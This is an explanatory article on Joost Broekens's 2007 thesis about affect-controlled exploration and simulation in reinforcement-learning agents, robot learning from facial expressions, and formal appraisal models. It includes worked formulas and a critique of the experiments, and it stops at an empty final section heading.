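# Joost Broekens's Leiden thesis on affect, learning and affect-controlled exploration

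## What did the thesis ask, and how can a learning program have a mood?

Joost Broekens's *Affect and Learning* (2007) is a doctoral thesis in computer science about how affect influences learning. Affect here means how positive or negative a situation is for an individual. Most of the thesis concerns simulated animals that learn to find food in small mazes by trial and error. Broekens gives each animal a mood signal, a number that rises when it collects more reward than it is used to and falls when it collects less. In one set of experiments, this number controls how readily the animal tries something new.

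Broekens defended the thesis at Leiden University on 18 December 2007, almost five years after starting doctoral work there. Joost Kok was the promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, and Fons Verbeek and Walter Kosters were copromotors.

Broekens gave equal weight to two aims. The first was to understand the mechanisms behind the links psychologists had found between affect and learning. The second was to find out whether affect is useful to a learning machine, above all for controlling how it learns.

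The first aim came from conflicting findings in psychology. Some studies tied better learning to positive affect, others to neutral affect, and others to both. Psychologists broadly agreed that affect influences thinking, but they knew little about how, partly because it is hard to induce an affective state in a person and then measure its effects. Broekens argues for computer models because a program will not run until somebody has filled in every step of the mechanism. This forces a vague theory to become a detailed one, and whatever the program does is in effect a prediction of that detailed theory. But the programmer supplies the missing details, so in all the experiments that follow, a result may owe as much to those choices as to the psychology that inspired them.

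Much of the thesis also appeared as papers, the two main ones written with Kosters and Verbeek. A version of Chapter 3, on exploration, became the conference paper *On affect and self-adaptation* (2007). Chapter 4, in which affect controls how widely an agent "thinks ahead", is a slightly revised version of *Affect, anticipation, and adaptation*. Leiden University's staff page on Broekens lists that paper in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* for 2007. Parts of the chapter go back to two papers from 2005. Chapter 6, on training a simulated robot with human facial expressions, appeared in 2007 as a paper with Haazebroek and, in extended form, as a book chapter. Chapter 7 sets out a formal notation for theories of emotion and grew from papers that Broekens wrote with DeGroot from 2004 onwards.

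### A mouse in a maze

Broekens uses reinforcement learning throughout the thesis. In this method, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. He chose it because it closely resembles instrumental conditioning, the process by which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The learning program is called an "agent", whether it represents an animal or a robot.

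Broekens explains the method with a simulated mouse in a maze of four places. From the start, the mouse can go up to a junction. To the left of the junction is cheese, with a reward of +1, and to the right is a room with a loud sound, with a reward of −1. (In reinforcement learning, a punishment is a negative reward.) Nothing else in the maze brings a reward, so the mouse at the start has no immediate reason to move in one direction rather than another.

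What it needs is an estimate of value: the reward it can expect from a place onward, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. A number called the discount factor, written γ, sets how much less. In the example γ is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward. The value of taking action a in place s is then

R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that the action leads to place s′, V is the value of that place, and the sum runs over all the places where the mouse might end up. Eating the cheese is worth 1. Turning left at the junction brings no reward itself but leads to a place worth 1, so it is worth 0.5. Turning right is worth −0.5. Going up from the start leads with certainty to a junction worth 0.5, and its value is therefore 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. Walking into a wall at the start leaves the mouse where it was, one step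 later, and is worth only 0.125. A mouse that knew all these numbers would go up, turn left and eat.

At first it knows none of them. It has to try actions, record what reward each one brought and where it led, and adjust its estimates. The record of where actions lead is the agent's learned model of the world. Over repeated trips, the value of the cheese spreads back to the junction and then to the start, so the mouse learns a whole sequence of moves from a single reward at the end.

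This raises a difficulty for every such learner. The mouse can exploit what it has learned by choosing the action that looks best in its current model, or it can explore by choosing a different action to learn something new. If it only exploits, it will keep eating the first cheese it found and never discover a larger piece further off, but if it only explores, it will keep going into the loud room. When the maze never changes, the well-known remedy is to explore a lot at the beginning and then gradually stop. Broekens concedes that standard methods of this sort are far better than affect at finding the best solution to a fixed problem.

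Animals and real robots, by contrast, have to live while they learn. A long period of pure exploration would eventually lead to a fatal mistake. Their world may also change after they have settled into a routine. They then have to notice the change and start exploring again, which a schedule that keeps reducing exploration does not allow. Broekens therefore has his agents act on their current model as though it were correct and update it as they go, with no separate exploration phase.

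A single number, β (also called the inverse temperature), can set the balance by determining how strictly the agent picks the action that looks best. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the best-looking action. β is a meta-learning parameter, a setting that governs how an agent learns but contains no information about the task, such as where the mouse's cheese is. Broekens proposes letting mood adjust such settings while the agent is working.

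### Emotion, mood and affect

Psychologists use the words emotion, mood and affect in many ways, so Broekens defines each. In the broad sense, an emotion is an urge to act, a facial expression, a feeling and a judgement of what has happened, all occurring together. In the narrower sense, it is a short, intense state directed at some object, whereas a mood is longer, weaker and has no particular object. Affect is whether the state is positive or negative. Researchers often split affect into valence, how good or bad the state is, and arousal, the body's readiness for action.

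Two of Broekens's examples show the differences. A car that overtakes dangerously on the motorway provokes an immediate emotion that is strongly negative and highly arousing. A person who learns of a missed chance to meet an old friend may be in a bad mood all day, with hardly any arousal. The thesis leaves out arousal, so it treats affect and valence as the same thing.

Broekens models mood, rather than a sudden fright or pleasure, because he wanted to connect his work with psychology experiments on the influence of mild, lasting states. In a typical experiment, the psychologist puts people into a slightly better or worse state before or during a task, for instance with pleasant pictures or a small gift, and hopes that the effect will last until the task is over. Broekens therefore models moderate good and bad moods and leaves out clinical depression and elation as too complex for the approach.

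It also matters in these studies that the gift is a surprise. Broekens sees a parallel in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns nothing from a reward it fully predicted. Many such programs learn from the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the value its latest experience suggests, which is zero when prediction is perfect. The parallel is loose because Broekens computes mood from the rewards themselves rather than from these errors, so a piece of cheese that the mouse fully expected still counts towards its recent rewards. The measure subtracts the usual level of reward, which is a rougher estimate of what the agent expects.

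### The formula

The mood signal has the name artificial affect and the symbol e_p. A value of 0 stands for negative affect, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for positive. With the symbols slightly simplified, Broekens defines it as

e_p = (r_short − (r_long − f·σ)) / (2·f·σ)

Here r_short is the agent's average reward per step over a recent stretch (50 steps in the exploration experiments), and it measures how well the agent is doing now. The second average, r_long, is the average of r_short over a longer stretch (375 steps in the same experiments), and it represents what the agent is used to. The standard deviation of r_short over that longer stretch is σ, which measures how far r_short usually strays from its average. The experimenter chooses the number f, which sets how sensitive the signal is.

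The formula is easier to read after a little rearranging:

e_p = 0.5 + (r_short − r_long) / (2·f·σ)

Mood, e_p, starts at a neutral 0.5 and moves up or down with the difference between the short-term and long-term averages, scaled by the usual variation. Suppose that f is 1, the long-term average is 0.20, σ is 0.10, and the short-term average is 0.12. The difference is −0.08. Dividing it by 2fσ, which is 0.20, gives −0.4, so e_p is 0.1, close to the negative end. A larger f makes mood respond less to the same difference, so with f at 2, e_p would be 0.3.

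When reward is steady, the two averages are equal, so e_p is 0.5 however large the reward is. A mouse that has long received large rewards is therefore in the same neutral mood as one that has long received small ones. Broekens presents this as a merit, since rewards that people anticipate do not shift their affect either.

If r_short were constant, σ would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero, so a program needs a rule for that case. In practice, an agent in a maze collects its reward in lumps, so r_short fluctuates around r_long even when nothing important has changed. The formula divides these fluctuations by their typical size, so small ones in steady conditions can move the signal as much as large ones in variable conditions. With f at 1, a dip of one standard deviation takes a neutral agent to 0, whether the dip is half its reward or a thousandth of it. Neutrality under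 steady conditions is therefore best understood as an average over many steps.

The formula also doesn't by itself keep e_p between 0 and 1. In the worked case, a short-term average of 0.05 would have given −0.25, and one of 0.35 would have given 1.25. The chapter that defines artificial affect mentions no limit. Two years earlier, in *Simulation, emotion and information processing*, Broekens and Verbeek (2005) had used the same formula under the name "pleasure" and cut the value off at 0 and 1. The thesis very probably does the same, because Chapter 4 treats 1 − e_p as running from 0 to 1.

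The idea of comparing two reward averages predates both works. Broekens credits it to Schweighofer and Doya's *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003). They wanted a learning program to set its own β, discount factor and learning rate (how much it corrects itself after each experience). Programmers usually chose these by hand or set them on a schedule, with β rising steadily during learning, but Schweighofer and Doya pointed out that a schedule doesn't work when the environment changes. Their method makes small random changes to the settings and moves them further in whichever direction brought more reward. They reported that it found suitable values in both static and changing environments.

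Broekens uses the comparison differently. In the thesis, the experimenter decides beforehand whether a good mood raises or lowers β, and the agent cannot discover that the other direction would work better. This makes the scheme simpler but less adaptable. It also lets Broekens directly test rival claims from psychology about what good and bad moods do, which would be harder with a program that tuned itself.

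Broekens argues that such a number can be called affect because it denotes how good or bad a situation is for the agent, which keeps the ordinary meaning of the word. He rejects the objection that defining affect only in terms of reward and punishment strips the concept of its meaning. Some theories of emotion, such as that of Rolls, already ground emotion in reward and punishment. For an artificial agent, rewards and punishments also define what it should pursue and avoid, so they are what good and bad mean for it.

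The last of these arguments is the strongest, because a simulated mouse has nothing at stake except the rewards its programmer wrote down. The first argument is harder to reconcile with the formula. A mouse that has spent a long time in a maze full of punishments scores 0.5, although its situation is bad by its own rewards. This is because e_p measures only whether things are going better or worse than usual, not whether they are good or bad. That may not matter for deciding when to explore, since a change for the worse is what the agent needs to notice, but e_p leaves more out as a model of affect in people. Broekens does not claim that the agents feel anything, and he puts "feeling positive" in quotation marks when describing them.

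## Should an agent explore when things go badly?

In Chapter 3 of the thesis, Broekens uses the mood signal to control β, the number that sets how strictly the agent picks the action that looks best. He could have made the agent explore more when it is doing badly or when it is doing well. An animal that is doing badly has reason to try something else, and one that is doing well has reason to carry on. But an animal that is doing well can also explore more safely, while one in trouble may not survive a mistake. Both arguments are sensible, and psychologists had produced evidence that seemed to support each.

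### Smiling babies and coloured letters

Rose, Futterweit and Jankowski (1999), in *The Relation of Affect to Attention and Learning in Infancy*, studied 84 infants aged 5, 7 and 9 months. They rated each infant's mood while it looked at a photograph, and timed its longest look. They also measured how fast the infant learned to tell a familiar face from a series of new ones. About half the infants showed positive affect, and these tended to look longer and learn more slowly than infants in a neutral mood.

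Broekens treats the shorter looks as a kind of exploration, because the infant's attention moves around more, and so he links positive affect with exploitation and neutral affect with exploration. The evidence is only a correlation, since the researchers did not put any infant into a good mood. They also compared positive affect with neutral affect, so their results don't cover bad moods. Broekens relies there on Hecker and von Meiser (2005), who suggested that people in a negative mood spread their attention more evenly.

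In 2004, Dreisbach and Goschke, in *How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control*, reported an experiment that suggests the opposite. On each trial, a student saw two letters or two digits in different colours. The student had to classify the one in the target colour, for instance as a vowel or a consonant, and ignore the other. After 40 trials, the target colour changed. In one condition, the target took a new colour and the distracter took the old target colour. In the other, the target took the colour the student had been ignoring and the distracter took a new colour. The psychologists measured how much the change slowed the students down, which they called the switch cost.

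Before every trial, 16 students saw a pleasant picture for a quarter of a second and another 16 saw a neutral one. The pleasant pictures almost eliminated the switch cost when the target had the new colour, but increased it when the distracter did, mainly on trials where the two items required different keys. Dreisbach and Goschke concluded that positive affect draws attention to anything new, which makes people more flexible but also easier to distract. Broekens saw this as an example of positive affect favouring exploration.

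The experiment matches his model poorly in two respects. Another 17 students saw unpleasant pictures, and their results were much like the neutral group's, so this study provides no evidence that bad moods make people more selective. The pleasant pictures also didn't change how the students rated their own moods. Dreisbach and Goschke had expected this because they thought of each picture as a quick reward signal, whereas the thesis models a lasting mood.

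### Two ways to connect mood and choice

Broekens built both connections. A type-A agent exploits more when affect is positive and explores more when it is negative. A type-B agent does the reverse. The experimenter chooses a lowest and a highest β, and the mood signal e_p, which runs from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), moves β between them:

type-A: β = β_min + e_p · (β_max − β_min)

type-B: β = β_min + (1 − e_p) · (β_max − β_min)

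The agent then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, a standard way of turning values into probabilities. The probability of choosing action a is

p(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(i))

where V(a) is the value of the place that action a leads to, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the actions i open to the agent. When β is 0, every term equals 1, which is why the choice is then random. As β grows, the term for the best action outgrows the others.

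In the worked example for the mood formula, a poor stretch of rewards left an agent with an e_p of 0.1. If β can vary between 3 and 6, a type-A agent in this mood has a β of 3.3 and a type-B agent 5.7. Suppose they choose between two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.5. The type-A agent takes the better one about 84% of the time and the type-B agent about 95%, so the type-A agent tries the worse-looking action about three times as often. In a neutral mood, both have a β of 4.5 and take the better action about 90% of the time.

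The rule multiplies β by the values, so halving every reward in a maze has the same effect on choice as halving β. With a β of 5, an agent may therefore pick the highest-valued action almost every time in a maze with large rewards, but only slightly favor it in one with small rewards.

Repeating a good route also helps the agents learn. An agent estimates the value of a place from the places that come next, giving more weight to those it has visited more often. If it keeps taking a good route, the values along that route come to reflect the goal at the end, whereas if it wanders, they also reflect dead ends and penalties. In Broekens's account, an agent needs to explore to find a solution and to exploit that solution to learn it.

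### When the food moves

The first test, the Alternating-Goal task, uses a maze with two arms, one ending in food and the other in water. Only one of them brings a reward (+2.0) at any time. The walls are patches of "lava", which the agent can cross at a penalty of −1.0. When the agent reaches the active goal, the trial ends and it starts again from the same place.

For the first 200 trials the reward is at the food. Broekens then moves it to the water without telling the agent, and moves it again every 200 trials. Each run has 1,000 trials and four switches, and the results are averages over 800 runs. He tests four type-A agents with different ranges of β, four type-B agents, and five control agents with β fixed at 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7.

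In the type-A agents, β behaved as Broekens intended. It dropped almost to its minimum when the reward disappeared, rose quickly towards its maximum once the agent had found the new goal, and then drifted back to the middle. At all four switches, every type-A agent found the new goal in fewer steps than any type-B or control agent. The difference was clearest at the last two switches, where the control agents took 1.25 to 2 times as many steps as the type-A agents.

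The control agents did find the new goal, because the values along the old route fall as an agent revisits it without reward, and the Boltzmann rule then makes its choices more even at any β. In a type-A agent, the drop in mood speeds this up. Controls with a β of 3 or 4 generally came closest to type-A agents, because they chose too randomly to become strongly tied to the old goal. But between switches, type-A agents settled on the shortest route of four steps, and these controls learned it less well because of the same randomness.

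Broekens checked the differences with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares how the results of two groups rank. For the first switch, he averaged the steps over the switch trial and the next two trials, and type-A did better in every comparison (p < 0.001). With 800 simulated runs per agent, even a small difference can reach that level, so the number of steps saved is more informative than the p-value.

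The controls make this a good test of the mood signal. A type-A agent whose β ranges from 3 to 7, or from 2 to 8, has a β of 5 in a neutral mood. One control kept β fixed at 5, and it took longer to find the moved goal. No other fixed value from 3 to 7 did as well as the type-A agent either, so the advantage came from changing β at the right moments.

The result was weaker at the fourth switch, where type-A agents still did significantly better on the trial in which the goal moved, but not on the trials that followed. Most comparisons again reached p < 0.001, but three of the four type-A agents beat the β = 6 control only at p < 0.01 or p < 0.05.

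Broekens writes that "a high static amount of exploration" does slightly better than affective control at later switches, but he probably meant a high static β, which means less exploration. He explains affective control's weaker result by saying that the agent has by then learned both arms well and only has to relearn which way to turn at the junction, so it needs less exploration. His results fit that explanation, since controls with a higher β did better than the other controls at the later switches. Even if he meant a high β, the tests he reports show only that type-A's lead had shrunk, and no control beat it on the switch trial. The benefit of exploring when things go badly seems to depend on how much the agent still has to discover.

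### Candy or food

In the second test, the Candy task, the environment stays fixed. Candy worth 0.25 lies near the start and food worth 1.0 lies farther away, and the agent can always reach either. It has to rely on the candy for reward while it looks for something better. Broekens raised the discount factor from 0.7 to 0.8 for this task, because an agent that discounts later rewards too heavily would be right to prefer the candy. At 0.7, a reward of 1.0 four steps beyond the candy is worth 0.24, slightly less than the candy, while at 0.8 it is worth 0.41.

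Broekens presents the results as curves averaged over 400 runs, without significance tests. A type-A agent with β between 2 and 8 learned to exploit the candy about as quickly as controls with β fixed at 6 or 10. Its reward per trial later rose steadily towards 1.0, the reward for the food. The control with β fixed at 4 also learned to prefer the food, but it was slow to exploit the candy and kept taking more steps than the type-A agent. The type-B agent did badly at both parts of the task.

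Broekens playfully suggests that the type-A agent "gets bored" with the candy, which in the formulas means that its mood returns to neutral. When the agent first finds the candy, its recent reward is above its usual reward, so its mood improves and β rises. Once the candy has become its usual reward, its mood is neutral again and β falls to 5, halfway between 2 and 8. At that β, an agent choosing between two actions that differ in value by 0.25 takes the worse one about 22% of the time, so it sometimes strays far enough to find the food. If the difference is 0.75, it takes the worse one only about 2% of the time, so a neutral agent can stay with the food once it has learned the larger value. The two rewards therefore have to differ considerably. Broekens confirmed in preliminary runs that even a type-A agent does not learn to prefer the food when the rewards are too similar.

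A bored type-A agent thus has a β of 5, so the most important control is an agent with a fixed β of 5. Broekens ran this control but left out its results, along with those for a β of 7, because they "did not add anything to the analysis". A β of 4 was enough to reach the food and a β of 6 was enough to exploit the candy quickly, so a fixed β of 5 might have done both almost as well as the type-A agent. Without its results, readers can't tell how much the changing mood contributed.

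The type-B agent has the same midpoint and did badly, so the direction of the coupling affects the outcome. This favours type-A over type-B, but the same difference between them could arise if type-B did harm and type-A did no better than a constant β of 5.

The Candy task is also a fixed problem, and Broekens concedes that standard methods solve such problems better. He did not test either maze with an agent that gradually reduces its exploration. His case for affect is that it helps when the world changes. He demonstrates this with the Alternating-Goal task, where a fall in reward is enough to make a type-A agent explore again.

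### Earlier agents with the same coupling

Other researchers had already connected bad moods with exploration. Gadanho (1999), in *Reinforcement learning in autonomous robots*, studied whether emotions could make artificial agents more flexible and self-sufficient. As Broekens describes the experiments, a simulated robot had to avoid walls and seek lights, and it could be happy, sad, afraid or angry depending on internal drives such as hunger and pain. The strength of its dominant emotion controlled the Boltzmann temperature, which is the inverse of β. The robot learned best when negative emotions raised the temperature, making it explore more.

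This is the type-A coupling, in an agent that learned with neural networks and had a quite different model of emotion. The agreement makes it less likely that Broekens's result is peculiar to his own program. Gadanho also let the strength of the emotion set the learning rate, so the robot learned nothing when no emotion was dominant. That slowed its learning, but it eventually learned to find food.

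McMahon and colleagues (2006) used a cruder switch that devoted each trial entirely to exploring or entirely to exploiting. Their agent was more likely to explore when its rewards were low and its value predictions were inaccurate, and it learned a grid-world task faster as a result. They scaled each reward between the lowest and highest available in the environment, so an agent that kept receiving large rewards never became bored. Broekens's signal returns to neutral however large the rewards are, and he regards the resulting boredom as a useful extension of their work. A drawback is that a type-A agent will also start to explore more when it has already found the best possible goal.

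### A second look at the students

Broekens argues that the apparent conflict between the type-A agents' success and what Dreisbach and Goschke found in people may not be real, because the pleasant pictures could have acted as rewards. Suppose the target is red and the distracter blue. On each of 40 trials, the student sees a pleasant picture and then responds to red and ignores blue, so the pictures in effect reward both habits.

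If blue then becomes the target, the student must respond to the colour that the pictures had trained them to ignore. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and it is generally harder than learning something new. This difficulty would explain why pleasant pictures increased the switch cost in that condition. If yellow becomes the target, the student has no such habit to undo, and Broekens expects the earlier reward to improve learning slightly.

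That second step is doubtful. If the pictures had rewarded responses to red, red should have been harder to ignore when it became the distracter, increasing the switch cost, but Dreisbach and Goschke found that the switch cost almost disappeared. Broekens also assumes that positive affect slowed the students down in general, but the overall difference in reaction time between the two groups was far from significant.

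The two psychologists had considered a closely related explanation, that positive affect strengthens the suppression of distracters. They reasoned that stronger suppression of blue should also reduce its interference before the switch. They found no sign of this, and they estimated that they had a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one after the switch. Stronger suppression should also have helped students ignore the new distracter, though this argument assumes that the help would offset the difficulty of responding to blue. Broekens does not discuss this analysis, which also counts against his version of the explanation if the reward worked by strengthening the habit of ignoring blue.

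He supports his reading with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose cards from decks that look good at first but lose money overall, or from decks with smaller gains that make money overall. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex have trouble abandoning the bad decks. Some researchers attributed this to a missing emotional signal, but Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence argued in a 2006 review that difficulty with reversal learning could also explain the results. Broekens also warns more broadly, and reasonably, that a psychologist who gives people pleasant pictures on every trial may be training them as well as changing their mood. He calls his account of the students "plausible, albeit speculative".

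The original finding has held up fairly well. Hefer and Dreisbach (2018), in *The volatile nature of positive affect effects*, describe growing evidence that positive affect makes people more flexible and distractible. The findings are less consistent on whether it also reduces proactive control, the use of advance information to prepare for a task.

Broekens concludes that both couplings are probably right, in different tasks and at different times. Dreisbach and Goschke suggest that a good mood may encourage exploration by signalling that it is safe to look around. This idea has little chance of succeeding in the mazes, because the worst that can happen to an exploring agent is a penalty of −1.0 for stepping on lava, after which it carries on. An agent that could die from a wrong step might do better to be careful when things go badly, as a type-B agent is.

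## What else did the thesis use affect for?

The agents in Chapter 3 could explore only by acting, so trying something new could mean stepping onto lava. In Chapter 4, Broekens lets agents first try out possible next actions in their learned model, and their mood controls how many they try. In Chapter 6, he uses a person's affect as feedback. A webcam records the person's face, and a simulated robot receives a smile as a reward and a frightened expression as a punishment.

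### Thinking as simulated action

Chapter 4 builds on the Simulation Hypothesis, which Broekens takes from Cotterill (2001) and Hesslow (2002). The hypothesis holds that thinking is internal simulation of behaviour, using the same sensory and motor systems the brain uses for real behaviour. A person who imagines walking to the kitchen goes through much of the same process as in the real walk but suppresses the movement. The person then imagines being in the kitchen, which can prompt another imagined action.

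The hypothesis appealed to Broekens mainly because it requires no special faculty for thought, so thought could have evolved gradually from the mechanisms for acting. He cites Foster and Wilson, who reported in 2006 that awake rodents internally replay the route to a food location in reverse, which suggests that simulation is not limited to humans.

In the model, a thought is one simulated interaction, meaning an action and what the agent would perceive after it. Working memory contains the interactions the agent is currently simulating, so mood can affect thinking by setting how many interactions enter working memory.

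### One step ahead

These agents see only their own cell and its four neighbours, so two different places can look the same. To tell them apart, an agent records sequences of up to ten past steps and combines the predictions from histories of different lengths. The agent has no β and takes the action with the highest combined value, choosing partly at random only when every action looks bad.

Before each action, the agent goes through five steps:

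1. It ranks the interactions that its model predicts could come next by their value, and selects some from the top of the list.
2. It feeds one of these into the model as if it had really happened. Since no real reward has arrived, the predicted value takes its place.
3. It returns the model to the present moment, then repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other selected interactions.
4. It chooses an action using the values that the simulation has changed.
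5. It restores the original values.

Suppose the stored value of turning left is 0.2, but the agent has since learned that the next step after the turn is worth 0.8. Normally, the model would not correct the 0.2 until the agent next turned left. Simulating the turn corrects the value early, so the agent uses 0.8 when choosing. After the choice, the value returns to 0.2, because errors would accumulate if the agent kept learning from its own predictions.

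The procedure resembles Dyna, a method Richard Sutton published in 1990, in which a program also practises in its learned model. But Dyna starts its simulations from random places, can include untried actions in them, and keeps what it learns. Broekens's agent can simulate only actions it has already tried, so he cautions that simulating every option is not really the same as exploring. Simulating can make the agent reconsider a low-valued option, but it can't reveal a new one.

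### Four ways to connect mood and thought

A threshold, t_s, sets the share of the ranked list that the agent simulates. At 0 it simulates only the best interaction, and at 1 it simulates all of them. Broekens proposes four ways for the mood signal e_p to set this threshold:

| Threshold | Negative mood (e_p = 0) | Neutral mood (e_p = 0.5) | Positive mood (e_p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_s = 1 − e_p | all | half | best only |
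| t_s = e_p | best only | half | all |
| t_s = 2 · abs(0.5 − e_p) | all | best only | all |
| t_s = 1 − 2 · abs(0.5 − e_p) | best only | all | best only |

The first formula resembles the type-A coupling, since a bad mood broadens the agent's thinking and a good mood narrows it. Broekens relates it to the infants studied by Rose and colleagues, and relates the second, its opposite, to Dreisbach and Goschke's students. The third makes the agent think more whenever its mood is strong, good or bad, because a strong mood may mean that something important has changed. The fourth reverses this as a control. (The chapter's list of strategies swaps the descriptions of the last two, but the formulas and the results agree with each other.)

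For comparison, he also ran agents with a fixed amount of simulation: none, the best interaction only, the best half, or all of them.

### A roadblock in front of the food

In the "switch-to-invest" maze, the agent starts in one of two arms on the left and has to find food in one of two arms on the right. Both locations change at random after every trial. Food is worth 1.0 for the first 250 trials. For the remaining 250, a roadblock with a penalty of 0.5 stands in front of each food location and the food is worth 1.75, so the agent has to accept a small loss to reach a larger reward.

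Here Broekens tested all four fixed strategies but only the first two mood formulas. He measured effort as the average number of steps per trial over a whole run. Agents without simulation needed more steps than all the others (p < 0.001), and agents that simulated everything generally needed fewer than agents that simulated only the best interaction. Both mood-controlled agents did about as well as those that simulated everything, while simulating considerably less.

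In an earlier version of this experiment, Broekens and Verbeek used a shorter task, with 255 trials and only the first formula. Their agent performed comparably while using about 33% as much simulation as simulating everything, and about 70% as much as simulating the best half.

Simulation helped more at a learning rate of 0.8 than at 1.0, because at 1.0 the agent already passes new information back in full after each real step. At that rate, with little or no forgetting, neither simulating everything nor mood control significantly outperformed simulating the best interaction.

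The statistics also make small differences look more certain than they are. Each mood-controlled strategy had 450 runs, but each fixed strategy had only 200 for any one setting of learning and forgetting. Broekens drew 450 samples from those 200 to match, so he must have counted some runs more than once. This barely affects the evidence for the large benefit of simulation, but it weakens the comparisons that only reached p < 0.05.

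The two opposite formulas gave nearly the same result. They differed in effort by at most about 5%, and the agent that thought more in a good mood seemed slightly better, but it also used more simulation. Both formulas select half the list in a neutral mood, so they should behave similarly whenever mood stays near the middle. Broekens recognised that the benefit might come from the amount of simulation and have nothing to do with affect. He also considered that the strength of the mood might matter, and tested this in a second maze.

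### When the cue changes its meaning

In the "cue-inversion" maze, a cue means that the food is in one arm, and no cue means that it is in the other. After 250 trials the meanings swap. Choosing the wrong arm brings a penalty of 0.5 and sends the agent back to the start.

Broekens tested all eight strategies with a learning rate of 1.0 and no forgetting. Simulating only the best interaction helped slightly. The other forms of simulation saved 0.6 to 1 step per trial, on trials averaging 11 to 13.5 steps. The results for three of the four mood formulas did not differ significantly from those for simulating everything, again with considerably less simulation.

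The exception was the formula that makes agents think more in strong moods. Its reverse did better (p < 0.001) but used much more simulation, so the amount of simulation could again explain the difference. To take the amount into account, Broekens defined a gain ratio:

gain = (steps without simulation − steps with the strategy) / (simulated interactions / steps with the strategy)

The gain is the number of steps saved per trial divided by the number of simulated interactions per real step. Suppose an agent without simulation takes 13 steps to find the food. A strategy that takes 12 steps and simulates 3 interactions at each has a gain of 1/3, or 0.33. Another that takes 11.9 steps and simulates 6 at each has a gain of 1.1/6, or 0.18. The second strategy is slightly faster, but its gain is lower because it simulates twice as much per step.

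By this measure, the best strategy was to simulate less when affect was positive and more when it was negative. It was the only strategy whose 95% confidence interval did not overlap with those for simulating everything or simulating the best half. Broekens concludes that this is the most beneficial way to connect affect and simulation, although he acknowledges that it did not save the most steps.

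The gain ratio shows that the strategy used simulation efficiently, but it can't show that mood was a good guide to when to simulate. Once extra simulation brings little further benefit, a strategy that simulates less gets a better ratio, however it decides when to do so. An agent that always simulated the best third of its list might have scored just as well. The Alternating-Goal task in Chapter 3 included a control of this kind.

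In Chapter 5, Broekens proposes an experiment that would settle this by fixing the total amount of simulation and using affect only to determine when it happens. Without that control, the results are stronger evidence for limiting simulation than for using mood to limit it. They also don't show which of the rival psychological findings is right, since opposite formulas worked almost equally well.

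Morgado and Gaspar (2005) had independently used affect to limit how much an agent thinks. In Broekens's description, the agent continually planned routes to food that changed location, and affect set both which information it considered and how long it could plan. It used its planning resources more efficiently than planners without affective control. Their measure of affect depended on progress towards a goal, so the efficiency gain does not seem to require a mood signal based on average reward.

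### Smiling at a robot

In Chapter 6, affect is a brief signal from a person, no longer the agent's own mood. The signal encourages or discourages the agent, much as a parent's expression does a child. Broekens studied this with EARL, a prototype framework for research on emotion, adaptation and reinforcement learning. EARL combines a program that recognises facial expressions, a learning agent, a slot for models of the agent's own emotions, and a physical robot head with movable eyes, ears and lips. The experiment used only the recognition program and the learning agent.

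The person wore nine blue stickers on the nose, lips and corners of the mouth, and above the eyebrows. They first posed neutral, happy and frightened expressions for the webcam, and the program stored where the stickers were relative to the nose. It then matched the live image to the closest stored expression. Broekens calls the method crude but says it worked almost perfectly as long as the person kept their head still.

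The simulated robot had to find food that gave a reward of 10 in a maze where it could move freely between grid positions. It had to turn left at one point and right at another that looked similar. It learned with neural networks and moved from exploration to exploitation on a fixed schedule, with β rising from 3 to 6 over 200 trials. It did not use the mood signal from the earlier chapters.

The program added the person's feedback to the reward from the maze. Broekens compared 200 runs without feedback with an average over 15 runs for the social condition, which had three settings:

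- In the first, a smile was worth 0.5 and a frightened face −0.5, during trials 20 to 30.
- In the second, they were worth 2 and −2, during trials 20 to 25.
- In the third, they were again worth 2 and −2, during trials 29 to 45. An extra neural network learned to predict the person's feedback in each situation, and after trial 45 its predictions replaced the person.

Broekens reports that two hours of smiling at the screen left a person exhausted, with "burning eyes and painful facial muscles". He therefore limited feedback to a single cell of the maze and slowed the simulation to one action per second while the robot was in that cell.

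In all three settings, the robot needed fewer steps to find the food while it was receiving feedback. In the first two, this advantage gradually disappeared after the feedback stopped, because the networks went back to learning from the maze's rewards alone. In the third, the robot kept its advantage by using the predicted feedback.

Broekens attributes the lasting benefit to this learned social reward. But the third setting also had more trials of feedback, 17 compared with 11 and 6 in the others. He explains the fading by saying that feedback ended before the robot had learned the whole path, so the longer period may itself have helped. Testing a robot with 17 trials of feedback and no prediction network would have separated the two explanations.

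The chapter's introduction says that the social robot learned "significantly faster", but no statistical test supports this. The evidence is a set of averaged learning curves without error bars or confidence intervals, and each social curve is based on far fewer runs than the non-social one. An early advantage is plausible because the robot received an extra reward on the way to the food. Broekens himself says that nobody would be surprised if such a reward helped.

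He also concedes that, for the robot, a button would have worked just as well as a smile. He argues that people already use their faces to communicate approval and would find it awkward to press buttons while a robot moved around in front of them. That is a reasonable argument for using faces, but he did not compare them with buttons.

A smile also doesn't always mean that the robot has just done well. Broekens (2011) warns in *Robot Learning from Feedback* that people mix comments on past actions with encouragement for future ones and attempts to direct the robot's attention. If a person smiles because the robot is about to turn the right way, a program that treats the smile as an ordinary reward may credit the robot's previous action instead. He says that how best to use human feedback in reinforcement learning is an open question.

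Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues later went further in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), showing in a simulation experiment that an agent can learn solely from feedback predicted from a trainer's facial expressions. Predicted feedback could be useful in practice because, as they note, people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little afterwards.

### A notation for theories of emotion

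Chapter 7 is about cognitive appraisal theories rather than learning. These theories explain emotions as the result of how a person evaluates events. They are often too vague to program, so Broekens devised a formal notation for them, used it to combine two theories, and built a computer model from the combined theory. His homepage lists the journal version, *Formal Models of Appraisal*, which he published with DeGroot and Kosters in 2008.

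## What became of the ideas?

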